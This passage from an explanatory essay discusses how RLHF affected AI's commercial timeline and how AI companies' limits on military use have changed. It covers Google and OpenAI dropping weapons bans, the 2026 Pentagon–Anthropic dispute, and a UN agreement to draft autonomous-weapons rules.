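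RLHF probably brought the commercial boom forward, perhaps by months. That is a guess, and it doesn't settle whether a delay would have been worthwhile. The critics' case depends on the extra time being useful for safety, while Christiano's depends on early experience with RLHF having taught researchers something they could not have learned later.

### What AI companies allow

Companies that train models on human preferences have loosened their limits on military use. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. That year Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, as the AI Now Institute recounts, and later made a deal with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In 2025, OpenAI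 and Anthropic each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over the remaining limits in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei's objection to the weapons was mainly that current models are not reliable enough, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. This objection is much narrower than Kuipers's, and better technology could remove it.

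President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures. The outcome of the litigation is unconfirmed. During the dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Both companies therefore had written limits in early 2026. But contractual limits last only as long as both sides agree to them, and the government had shown that it was prepared to penalize a supplier that refused to give way.

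Governments may eventually set limits of their own. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

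Rules on weapons would probably not restrict preference learning itself, because banning a method for fitting scores to people's choices would also ban much of civilian AI. They could still affect which projects the Pentagon pays for. For example, if the rules required a person to control each attack, an army would have more use for research on robots that ask before acting and less for research on robots that have learned when not to ask.
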